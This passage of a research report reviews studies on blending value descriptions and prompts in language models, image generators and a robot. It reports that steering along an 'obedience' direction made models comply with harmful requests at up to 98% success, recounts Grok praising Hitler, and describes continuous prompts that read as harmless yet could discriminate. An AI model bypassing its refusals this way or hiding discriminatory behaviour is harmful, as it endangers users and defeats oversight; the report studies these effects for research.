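where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers that follow each instruction. A model that writes in lowercase 75% of the time and in capitals 25% of the time has a bias of 0.5 towards lowercase. Many of the measured biases were larger than that. Every model preferred lowercase to capitals and answers of more than ten sentences to shorter ones, while preferences about word count differed between models. By analogy, a prompt that gives honesty and kindness a sentence each could have an effective α of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the model's existing preference.

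The scoring could not identify a compromise. An answer of 175 words, halfway between 50 and 300, counted as following neither instruction. Answers that mixed capitals with lowercase, or gave an English text with a French translation, were counted the same way. Some of the apparent failures may have been attempts to satisfy both instructions.

The models seldom mentioned the conflict. With priority set by position, the share of answers that acknowledged it ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 70B. Of the GPT-4o answers that acknowledged it, 47.9% followed the priority instruction, 0.7% followed the other and 51.4% followed neither. A developer who reads only the tutor's replies will usually see no sign that its two instructions conflicted.

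### Conflicts between values

Formatting rules are a limited substitute for values, because a reply can be partly honest and partly kind but cannot be both under 50 words and over 300. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used conflicts between values instead. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write more than 300,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

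Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), then matched each reply to a point on that scale. Each of the two values had its own scale, so a reply that favored both could score high on both.

At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Some differences corresponded to which company made the model. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to prioritize efficiency.

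Five of the twelve models were from OpenAI, which trains them to follow the same Model Spec. They still settled many conflicts differently, partly because the Spec's own rules conflicted. Under the 2025 version, models had to assume that users have good intentions and also restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from either a researcher or an attacker, a model would break one of these rules whether it helped or refused. Judges found that all five models violated the Spec on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

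The three AI models used as judges often read the Spec differently, and any two agreed on about 70% of replies. In one case, a homeschooling parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a curriculum that omitted both topics because it stated nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission itself to be a breach of factual accuracy. So even a long value description can leave open how to weigh two of its principles. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, so these contradictions may be gone.

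Zhang and colleagues compared different models, and the differences between companies' models cannot show whether a single model compromises between values or alternates between them. Their scales could be used to test this by scoring many answers from one model to the same request.

### Values from the prompt and values from training

The values a model acquired in training also influence how it responds to a prompt with two value descriptions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms to express a value when prompted to as it does by default.

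In their conference slides, Han and colleagues use xAI's chatbot Grok to illustrate how prompting can go wrong. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its system prompts had included instructions to be "anti-woke" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided there was good evidence for them. The second instruction combines a permission with a limit, and Grok followed only the permission when it praised Hitler. The incident is weak evidence about mixed instructions, although it looks like dominance. It was not an experiment, and the prompt and posts alone don't show whether Grok would have behaved differently without either phrase. The prompt also didn't include a request for a midpoint between two values.

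The experiment by Han and colleagues was more controlled. They used the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, among them benevolence, achievement, power and security. They collected 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots and had models answer them with an empty system prompt and again with one that began, for example, "You value Stimulation". Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each layer, Han and colleagues then computed

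value vector = average activation over answers that express the value − average activation over answers that do not

Han and colleagues derived an "intrinsic" vector for each value from answers to the empty prompt, and a "prompted" vector from answers to the value prompt. The two vectors pointed in partly similar directions at every layer. The researchers subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the other, to isolate what was distinctive about it. For example, if the intrinsic vector were (3, 1) and the prompted one (2, 0), removing the prompted direction from the intrinsic vector would leave (0, 1).

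They then added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered questions. The prompted vectors changed the expressed values more, while the intrinsic ones made the responses more varied. This was partly because of which words each vector made more likely. The prompted vector for achievement, for instance, favored a narrow set of words such as "success". Removing the overlap between the two kinds of vector weakened their effect, which suggests that the shared part represents much of the value itself.

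Schwartz places the ten values on a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. Han and colleagues found clusters consistent with that circle when they reduced the ten shared directions in one model to two dimensions, which kept 72.5% of their variation. As with the circle of months, the straight-line midpoint of two opposite values would lie near the center.

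The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues suspected that it represented general obedience to the prompt. To test this, they pushed models along the average difference. This made the models express a value more when the prompt began "You value" and less when it began "You do not value". The same push made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Combined with a system prompt that encouraged compliance, it had success rates of up to 98% on two standard test sets, with up to nine attempts per request.

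This matters for any blend of value vectors. Suppose each prompted vector is the sum of a value part, s₀ for honesty or s₁ for kindness, and the same obedience part d. Blending two prompted vectors gives

(1 − α)(s₀ + d) + α(s₁ + d) = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁ + d

so the amount of obedience is the same at every α. If the honesty vector instead comes from the model's default answers and has no obedience part, the blend is

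(1 − α)s₀ + α(s₁ + d) = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁ + αd

Raising α would then make the tutor more obedient as well as kinder, and a student who demanded praise might get more of it just because the tutor was more obedient. The obedience part varies somewhat from value to value; the average difference accounted for 48–68% of the variation. Obedience may therefore not stay exactly constant even with two prompted vectors, but extracting both the same way removes the larger error.

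## Averaging word and prompt embeddings at the input

The tutor's developer can also blend the two descriptions just before the first layer, by averaging their input embeddings position by position and giving the model the result in place of a written prompt. Such experiments have used single nouns, logical operators, math problems and instructions for classifying reviews. They show how models handle blended inputs in general, so they are only indirect evidence about blended values.

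### Arithmetic with word vectors

Mikolov and colleagues made embedding arithmetic famous in 2013 with an analogy test. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program calculates

king + (woman − man)

and returns the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The famous answer is "queen".

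The program usually gets such answers only because a rule stops it from returning any word in the question. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped the rule, the closest word was the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that without the rule, accuracy on the standard test fell from 74% to 21%, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". The rule also exaggerated some evidence of bias. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program answered "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it.

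Even with the rule in place, many correct answers come from the closeness of related words. Linzen got 70% of plurals right by ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbor of the singular. Moving in the opposite direction, by subtracting the difference instead of adding it, still got 45% right. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain why. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the right answer is the sum of three products:

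king · queen + (woman − man) · (queen − king) + (woman − man) · king

The first product measures how close "king" already is to "queen", and only the second measures whether the two differences point the same way. Across forty kinds of relation, the first product was large compared with the other two.

Fournier and colleagues then measured the directions separately. If embeddings encode the relation between a country and its capital, the steps from France to Paris and from China to Beijing should be more parallel than the steps from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. By this standard, several popular sets of embeddings encode regular relations. The critics' results therefore don't rule out such directions. But the steps for different pairs are only roughly parallel, so a step copied from one pair rarely lands closest to the intended word of another.

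### The point between two words

The analogy test adds a difference to a word, but one of Linzen's comparisons comes close to testing what lies between two words. It omits "man" and finds the word nearest to the midpoint of "woman" and "king". This gave the intended answer in roughly 12–32% of cases, depending on the embeddings, compared with 53–60% for the full method. The midpoint of two words is thus sometimes close to a word that combines them, as "queen" combines "woman" and "king". This report calls that a conjunction. The result again depends on excluding the words in the question from the possible answers.

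If the search doesn't exclude the endpoints, a third word is seldom the closest to their midpoint. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the endpoints have a cosine similarity of c. A third word is closer to the midpoint than the endpoints are only if its average similarity to them is above (1 + c)/2. This threshold is 0.5 for unrelated endpoints (c = 0) and 0.8 for endpoints with c = 0.6.

The embeddings of opposites are often close together because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites can appear in nearly identical ones. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "The water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes opposites as sharing a subject, such as temperature, while differing along one axis within it. If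 "hot" is (5, 1) and "cold" is (5, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.92 and their midpoint is (5, 0). That midpoint might work like "lukewarm", or it might only convey that the sentence is about temperature. The midpoint of "honest" and "dishonest" could likewise convey only that the sentence is about honesty.

Averaging also shortens vectors. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports measurements on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in blank positions. The experiment blended the blank's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of the four most likely tokens, at α = 0.5. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the blend was shorter than both at 99.4% of positions. Its direction was 59.9% of the way from one to the other, rather than halfway.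 Since each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, a shorter input has less influence relative to what the layers add. A change in behavior at α = 0.5 could therefore come partly from the vector's length.

### Apples, bananas and logical operators

Language models can nevertheless make sense of some points between words. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, put blended words into ordinary prompts for six open models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, without changing the models' weights. In their main example, ★ stands for

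(1 − α) · apples + α · bananas

As α rose, Llama 3 8B's answer to "Are ★ red?" moved smoothly from yes to no. The model called ★ a fruit at every α, and it continued "Alice bought some ★ at the" as it would with an ordinary noun. When the prompt was "The most common colour for ★ is", Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 answered "green" for intermediate blends. Similarly, blends of "cats" and "dogs" were always called animals, but whether they were said to meow depended on α.

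The smooth change from yes to no is a change in probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a 50% chance still answers either yes or no each time it samples, so its answers are a mixture of the two. A yes-or-no question allows no intermediate answer, so it cannot reveal a compromise. The fruit and animal questions show that a blend can keep what its endpoints have in common. If this also holds for value descriptions, a blend of two descriptions that both forbid insults should forbid them too.

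Marro and colleagues tested how general the effect was with 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair. One question was about a property both objects have, two were about a property only one has, and one was about a property neither has. They moved from one object to the other in 40 steps and recorded the steepest change in the answer's probability, divided by the probability's total range. This figure would be 1 if the probability changed evenly as α went from 0 to 1. It averaged 6.2, so the steepest change was about six times as fast as an even change. Half of the questions have the same correct answer for both objects, and small fluctuations in those cases may have inflated the average.

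In 20.8% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point went at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two endpoints. The share ranged from 9.5% for Gemma 2 to 32.4% for Llama 3. Testing only α = 0 and α = 1 would miss these cases, in which a blend did something that neither word did alone. The excursions were mostly small, averaging 0.03 over all cases.

Marro and colleagues also blended the names of logical operators, which take two statements and return true (1) or false (0).

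| Statements | AND | OR | XOR | NAND | NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper uses the pairs AND–OR, AND–XOR, AND–NAND and OR–NOR, and reports "fuzzy" operators whose outputs are best described by numbers between 0 and 1. AND and OR differ only when exactly one statement is true, so a faithful blend of them would be uncertain only then. AND and NAND differ in every row of the truth table, so a faithful blend at α = 0.5 would always return 0.5 and be useless as an operator. Blending "Be honest" with "Do not be honest" would have the same problem.

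The operator experiment is weak evidence because the models often got the ordinary operators wrong, and so failed the test of correct endpoints. A value of 0.6 for a blend might come from errors in handling AND. The fuzzy values also appear to be probabilities of a definite answer, so they too describe mixtures.

In the same paper, Marro and colleagues also test weakening a word by reducing its influence on attention while keeping its embedding unchanged. They multiply each token's contribution to attention by a number they call its duration, normally 1, and move the following positions closer to match. In principle, the developer could put both descriptions in the prompt and give one a duration of 1 − α and the other α.

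The results suggest that a word at half duration may not mean what the developer expects. When a prompt repeated "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned, Llama 3's answer passed through every number from 1 to 4 as the durations changed. When "13" was shortened in "The sum of 24 and 13 is", Llama 2 moved towards answers beginning with 2, as if "13" had become a single digit and the sum were 24 + 1 or 24 + 3. If the shortened "13" had acted like a smaller number such as 6.5, the answer would have been about 30. Across the six models, an answer that treated the shortened number as a single digit became the most probable number at some duration in 87% of the sums that the models could do normally. By analogy, "strictly honest" at half duration might act like a shorter instruction instead of a milder one.

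### Whether green is a compromise

Only the answer "green" shows more than a shift from one endpoint's answer to the other's. Marro and colleagues take it to mean that the models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. The hue between red and yellow is orange, so green is not a blend of the two. But it is not clearly an artifact, because unripe bananas and some apples are green.

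Green could also be the most likely answer without any intermediate fruit, if it is the second choice for both endpoints. Suppose a model gives apples a 60% chance of "red" and 40% of "green", and bananas a 60% chance of "yellow" and 40% of "green". Averaging these probabilities gives 30% for red, 30% for yellow and 40% for green, so green becomes the most likely answer even though its probability hasn't changed. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to find that green is more probable in the middle than at either end. On the yes-or-no questions, blends sometimes fall outside the endpoints' range, so averaged probabilities cannot explain every result.

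The tutor could also produce a shared second choice. Suppose the honest tutor would most likely call the story weak and the kind tutor would most likely praise it, but each might instead ask what the student was trying to achieve. At α = 0.5, that question could become the most likely reply. It would conflict with neither value, but it wouldn't tell the student what the tutor thought of the story. An experimenter who scored it as moderately honest and moderately kind would wrongly record a compromise.

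### From one word to a whole description

To blend two sentences, a developer needs a rule for which words to average. "Be strictly honest" and "Put kindness first" both have three words, so the obvious rule averages "be" with "put", "strictly" with "kindness" and "honest" with "first". None of these pairs matches in meaning. If the developer rewrites the second description as "Be very kind", the pairs make sense, although the value has hardly changed. The blend therefore depends on word order as well as on the values described.

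The developer can avoid this with matching sentences such as "Put honesty first" and "Put kindness first", which reduces the task to blending one word. The two sentences must still have the same number of tokens. Marro and colleagues replaced only one object with another in each question, and 40.7% of their cases were unusable because the two versions had different numbers of tokens. Two long published specifications would not match word for word. Some work on image generators handles such mismatches by aligning related tokens before blending.

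When the descriptions differ in length, an experimenter can add zero vectors to the shorter one or stretch it. If zeros are added at the end, the last vectors of the longer description are averaged with zero, which halves them at α = 0.5. Stretching fills the gaps between words with blends of their neighbors. For example, stretching "Put kindness first" evenly over five positions adds a blend of "put" and "kindness" and a blend of "kindness" and "first", so two of the five vectors are artificial even before the description is mixed with one about honesty.

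Averaging is harder still when only one text contains "not". With "Do not soften criticism" and "Do gently soften criticism", the second position holds a blend of "not" and "gently", which the model has to treat as forbidding softness, permitting it or something in between. Models have trouble even with an ordinary "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models kept the same answer in 37–71% of cases after the question was negated, for example by giving "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They traced successful negation to parts of the network that suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category, such as "Paris". How a blended "not" affects these parts is an open question.

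A separate text-embedding model, which compresses a whole text into one vector, would remove the difference in length. But these models tend to represent negation weakly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors. In *Sentence Smith*'s tests (2025), negating a sentence confused embedding models in 29% of cases, compared with about 9% when a word was replaced with a more general one. If "never flatter" and "flatter" have nearly the same vector, a small error in the blend could matter more than α.

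### Averaging instructions for the same task

Whole prompts can still work when averaged together if they give nearly the same instruction. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025), Zhuang, Liu and colleagues collected prompts that GPT-4o and Claude had written for classifying texts. They used 96 prompts for judging whether a review is positive or negative, 32 for identifying one of six emotions, and 40 for classifying financial news. The prompts were 2 to 16 words long. For each task, the researchers stretched every prompt to the length of the longest, averaged them into one prompt, and placed it before each of ten worked examples.

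The table compares the accuracy of the blended prompt with the average accuracy of the individual prompts, in percent. The first three datasets contain movie reviews.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: single → blend | Mistral 7B: single → blend | Gemma 7B: single → blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 91.6 → 92.7 | 89.3 → 92.2 | 86.7 → 92.3 |
| SST2 | 94.1 → 94.5 | 91.1 → 94.0 | 87.2 → 93.3 |
| IMDB | 87.3 → 95.4 | 85.1 → 92.8 | 87.3 → 93.9 |
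| Emotion | 53.8 → 51.8 | 54.9 → 51.6 | 50.8 → 50.3 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 68.8 → 72.3 | 70.8 → 73.4 | 72.6 → 74.4 |
| Average | 79.1 → 81.3 | 78.2 → 80.8 | 76.9 → 80.8 |

The blend did better than the average prompt in twelve of the fifteen comparisons, all except the three on the Emotion dataset, which has the most categories. The models performed this well even though averaging scrambles much of the word order and shortens the vectors. The experiment resembles the test of paraphrased endpoints, in which blending two wordings of one value should change nothing.

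The experiment does not test intermediate meaning, because there is no task halfway between two requests to classify the same review. It also compares the blend with the average across prompts, including poor ones, so the best single prompt may have beaten the blend. The ten worked examples already showed the models what to do, so a blend that conveyed almost nothing might have done equally well. A run with no instruction would have tested this. A tutor running on a blended value description usually has no such examples.

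The main experiments in the same paper blend tokens while the model is writing. Normally the model picks one token and receives that token's embedding as its next input. Zhuang and colleagues instead fed back an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Average accuracy on four reasoning and programming benchmarks fell from 72.9% to 61.0% for QwQ-32B and also fell for two of the three other models, while Gemma 3 27B improved slightly. They then gave extra weight to the token the model had picked:

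weight of token i = (H · pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) · yᵢ) / (β + 1)

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, yᵢ is 1 for the picked token and 0 for the rest, H measures the model's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. With this formula, all four models improved, by an average of 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. If β = 1 and H = 0.2, the picked token gets at least 90% of the weight, so the successful blends can stay very close to a real token. The failures of the plain average are harder to interpret because the blended input did not show which token the model had just written, which could have caused errors even if the blending itself was harmless.

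### Reading a blend back as text

A developer who has blended two value descriptions might ask the model to put the blend into words. Marro and colleagues tried this with a blend of the single words "apples" and "bananas", using the prompt "Repeat the word ★". The models produced words related to apples or bananas, never a word for something in between, although several of them answered that the same blend was green. The repeated word was therefore a poor guide to a model's other answers about the blend.

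Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, blend whole math problems to create training problems of kinds that are rare in a model's existing data. They choose two problems from a sparsely filled region of the model's embedding space, multiply each token's embedding by an attention weight, pad the shorter problem with zeros and average the two. The model receives the average after an instruction to copy or rephrase the input without solving it. A larger model, Mistral Large, then turns the decoded text into a finished problem with a solution.

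After training on 500 of the finished problems, Mistral 7B scored 62% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 35% after training on 500 problems made from randomly chosen examples. With 4,500 problems, the gap shrank to 2.3 points (74.6% against 72.3%). But the larger model was given both original problems along with the decoded text, labeled a "partial example", and was told to write a new problem conceptually between the originals. It could have done so without the decoded text. Jayaraman and colleagues scored only the models trained on the finished problems, so the gains do not show that averaging produced an intermediate problem. Choosing examples from sparse regions may account for much of the benefit.

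Another way to read a blend is to replace each of its vectors with the nearest word. An older finding shows how misleading this can be. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors that training adjusts until a model performs a task well. They trained such prompts for GPT-2 to minimize

error on the task + γ · distance from a chosen text

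where γ sets how closely the vectors must match the text. They used five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on four of the five tasks, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% relative to prompts trained without the extra condition. One prompt for rating movie reviews read as a line of computer code. Another classified news stories by topic, although its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

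Prompts whose nearest words described the right task did no better than prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant to it. The loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that a deep network can produce very different outputs from input vectors that are close together.

Khashabi and colleagues searched for these prompts deliberately, whereas a blend is just a point on a straight line, so their result does not show that blends usually behave in ways their nearest words don't describe. It does mean that the developer cannot check a blended tutor by reading those words. At α = 0.4, the nearest words might still be "Be strictly honest" after the tutor has begun to flatter. Khashabi and colleagues also describe how someone could exploit this mismatch by selling a continuous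 prompt for ranking résumés that reads as a harmless instruction but discriminates against a minority.

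## Blended text instructions in image generators and robots

With an image generator, anyone can see what a blended instruction produced. Suppose a user blends "lion" and "cat" at α = 0.5 and generates ten pictures. Five lions and five house cats would be a mixture. Ten animals with a short mane and a cat's face would be compromises, a lion sitting beside a cat would be a conjunction, and a malformed, five-legged animal would be an artifact. Robots allow a similar check, because observers can see whether an arm puts the cheese on the cabinet. The experiments in this section blend nouns, art styles and household tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about blended values.

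### How text guides an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Three of the four image studies below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model in which the list has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. These vectors have passed through a transformer, so each reflects the words before it as well as its own, unlike the rows of an embedding matrix.

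The text then influences the picture through cross-attention, which computes its weights aᵢⱼ by the same formula as attention inside a language model but moves information from the text to the picture. For position i in the picture and position j in the text,

output at i = sum over j of aᵢⱼvⱼ

The formula compares the query qᵢ, which comes from the picture, with each key kⱼ. The model computes the key kⱼ and the value vⱼ by multiplying the text vector cⱼ by the fixed matrices W_K and W_V, respectively. ("Value" here is a technical name for a vector, unrelated to ethics.) A region that is becoming an animal's head might give most of its weight to the position that holds "lion" and so receive the features of a lion. The model repeats this process in several layers at every step. To blend two prompts, an experimenter averages their lists of vectors position by position and gives the model the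 result.

### Two nouns in one picture

In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) counted how often such a blend puts both nouns in one picture. They drew 1,000 random pairs from a list of common, easily pictured nouns and put each noun into the prompt "a photo of a ...". They blended each pair of prompts at one random α between 0.1 and 0.9 and generated ten images from the blend. A program compared every image with both nouns and counted a noun as present if its similarity to the image exceeded a threshold.

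The table gives the percentage of pairs that met each condition.

| α | Both nouns in the same image, at least 2 of 10 | Both nouns in the same image, at least 5 of 10 | Each noun in at least 2 of 10, together or apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.3 | 41.6 | 18.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.1 | 30.2 | 86.2 |
| 0.7 | 34.8 | 11.6 | 41.1 |
| 0.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 |

Images with both nouns were most common at the midpoint, but even there only 30% of pairs produced them in at least half the images. For another 24% of pairs at the midpoint (86.2 minus 62.1), each noun appeared in at least two images but the two rarely appeared together, which is closer to a mixture. The order of the nouns was random, so the gap between 25.7% at α = 0.1 and 14.3% at α = 0.9 is probably due to chance, and other gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference.

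The count lumps conjunctions and compromises together. Blending "calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, which shows both in full, while blending "armour" and "spider" gave an armored spider. Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that the first kind occurs when photographs often show the two things together, and the second when one noun can serve as an adjective. The program can also detect something that isn't in the image, especially when the image is abstract. Counts at α = 0 and α = 1 would have shown how often this happens.

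### What people count as a good blend

Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared embedding averaging with three methods that keep the prompts separate. "Switching" uses the first prompt for the early denoising steps and the second for the rest. "Alternating" changes prompts at every step. "Splitting" gives the first prompt to the earlier layers of the network and the second to the later ones.

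One hundred people aged 19 to 25 ranked the four results for each of 22 pairs by how well they showed a coherent blend. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Kind of pair | Averaging | Switching | Alternating | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class (lion–cat) | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| Different classes (turtle–broccoli) | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Compound words (tea–pot) | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
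| Portrait and painting | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Two buildings | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| All pairs | 2.75 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

Averaging ranked last overall but tied for first when the two concepts were of the same class. However, the similarity of two concepts did not reliably predict how averaging would rank for that pair. Its best rank was 1.44, for turtle and broccoli, and one of its worst was 3.44, for rocket and carrot.

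These ranks only compare the methods with each other, so they don't show whether any blend was good. They also reflect each method's best images, because Olearo and colleagues picked the most appealing of ten by hand. Results varied greatly with the seed. In some blends, one concept dominated. The midpoint of "car" and "lego bricks" was an almost ordinary car, and some blends of a corgi and a duck at a 25:75 ratio looked like only one of the two animals.

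One test, the closest to blending values, combined "A portrait of a man" with the word "anger", "happiness" or "sadness". All four methods conveyed the emotion. Switching and splitting usually changed the man's expression, while averaging and alternating sometimes replaced the man altogether. If averaging value descriptions worked similarly, a blend meant to make the tutor's criticism kinder might produce a kind reply that leaves out the criticism.

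### Why equal steps in α give unequal steps in the picture

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, proved that averaging two text embeddings is the same as averaging their keys and values in cross-attention. Multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves averages, so

W_K[(1 − α)c₀ + αc₁] = (1 − α)K₀ + αK₁

and likewise for the values with W_V. The attention weights, however, pass through softmax, which does not preserve averages. Suppose one region of the picture scores the first text position 6 points above the second under one prompt and 6 points below it under the other. If the query stays the same, the difference at α is 6 − 12α. The first position then gets 99.8% of the weight at α = 0, 95% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5, 5% at 0.75 and 0.2% at 1. About nine-tenths of the change takes place in the middle half of the range.

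Generated images also changed unevenly. He et al. generated images at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for random pairs of simple nouns and measured the visual difference between neighboring images. The largest of the four differences was often much larger than the average of the other three. They suspect a cause other than softmax. The model uses the text again at every step, which may amplify the endpoint with the larger weight. In a related demonstration, they prompted the model with "dog" for five of 25 steps and with "car" for the rest, and it still generated a dog.

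Averaging the text also leaves much of the picture's layout uncontrolled. He and colleagues copied attention keys and values from one image into the generation of another. Copying them from self-attention, which links positions within the picture, reproduced the layout almost exactly, but copying them from cross-attention did not. Their method, AID, therefore blends self-attention as well. It also places more values of α where the picture changes fastest.

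The uneven spacing alone made the steps more equal, raising a smoothness score from 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 means perfectly equal steps. It barely changed image quality, measured by the statistical distance between the blended images and ordinary ones (117 compared with 118, where lower is better). One version of the full method reduced this distance to 51. A developer can therefore even out the steps of a dial without improving the model's behavior at intermediate settings.

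AID has two versions, which differ in whether they average before or after softmax. The "inner" version averages the keys and values, as above. The "outer" version runs attention once for each prompt and averages the results:

(1 − α) · attention(Q, K₀, V₀) + α · attention(Q, K₁, V₁)

Inner blending tends to fuse the concepts. Given "banana" and "pen", it drew a pen shaped like a banana. Outer blending tends to preserve the layout and lets both concepts appear in one image. So the same endpoints and α can produce something like a compromise or something like a conjunction, depending on the order of two operations inside the network.

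He and colleagues also asked people to choose the best sequence of images in 320 trials. Plain averaging of text embeddings won 8.75% of the votes for similar pairs, such as a lion and a tiger, and 1.16% for dissimilar ones, such as a dragon and a banana. Almost all the other votes went to the two versions of AID. This agrees with the finding that averaging suits concepts of the same class, but averaging received only a handful of votes.

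### Matching the words before blending them

Position-by-position averaging can pair unrelated words in picture prompts, as it did with the tutor's two descriptions. "A man holding a ginger cat" and "A man holding a black cat" differ only in the color. Rewording the first as "A ginger cat is being held by a man" keeps the scene the same but pairs "ginger" with "man" and "cat" with "holding". Huberman, Mokady and colleagues (2026) fix this in two stages in *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending*.

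A language model first rewrites both prompts as structured descriptions with the same fields in the same order, such as objects and lighting. It uses parallel wording, so that "knight" in one text stands where "cowboy" stands in the other. The two words may still split into different numbers of tokens, so the second stage matches tokens by their vectors. It calculates the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between token i of the first text and token j of the second, considers only tokens from the same field, and computes

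match score = Sᵢⱼ / τ + b · (closeness of the two positions)

where b sets how much position counts and τ, the temperature, is 0.05. For each token j, softmax turns the scores into weights over the tokens of the first text. The weighted average of those tokens' vectors becomes the partner of token j, and ordinary interpolation follows.

The small temperature puts most of the weight on the best match. If two candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and are equally close in position, dividing by the temperature of 0.05 gives 18 and 14, and the better match gets 98% of the weight. Without the division it would get only 55%, and the partner would already be a nearly even mix of two words before any blending.

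Huberman and colleagues tested the method on 540 image edits, each at six strengths, using newer image models than Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares versions of the method on one of these models. The last column shows how closely each step followed the requested change.

| Version | Unevenness of steps (lower is better) | Agreement with the requested change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
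| Direct interpolation | 1.157 | 0.189 |
| Rewriting only | 0.713 | 0.198 |
| Token matching only | 0.749 | 0.051 |
| Both, without the temperature | 9.498 | 0.302 |
| Both | 0.530 | 0.393 |

The full method halved the unevenness and doubled the agreement. Token matching alone gave lower agreement than direct interpolation, so the vectors helped only once the texts had the same structure. Another editor, trained with a strength setting, produced more even steps (0.246) but followed the requested change less closely (0.259). The test was also fairly easy, because the model received the original image along with the text and each edit changed at most two attributes.

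The same repair could help with value descriptions of different lengths. A language model could rewrite two specifications under shared headings so that their rules about criticism line up. But a rule about medical advice that appears in only one text has no match, and Huberman and colleagues note that the method can fail when the rewritten texts don't correspond correctly. The repair also changes the endpoints, because at α = 0 the model receives the first text's content rearranged to fit the second text's tokens. The tutor's developer would therefore have to check that the model still follows the original honesty description.

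### A robot that moves from one task to another

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) blended instructions for π₀, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, π₀ completed 95–98% of the tasks it had trained on, which included putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting the bowl on top of a cabinet. It failed every time it was asked to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, a task that combines the beginning of the first with the end of the second. On 20 such recombined tasks, each run ten times, it succeeded in 9% of runs.

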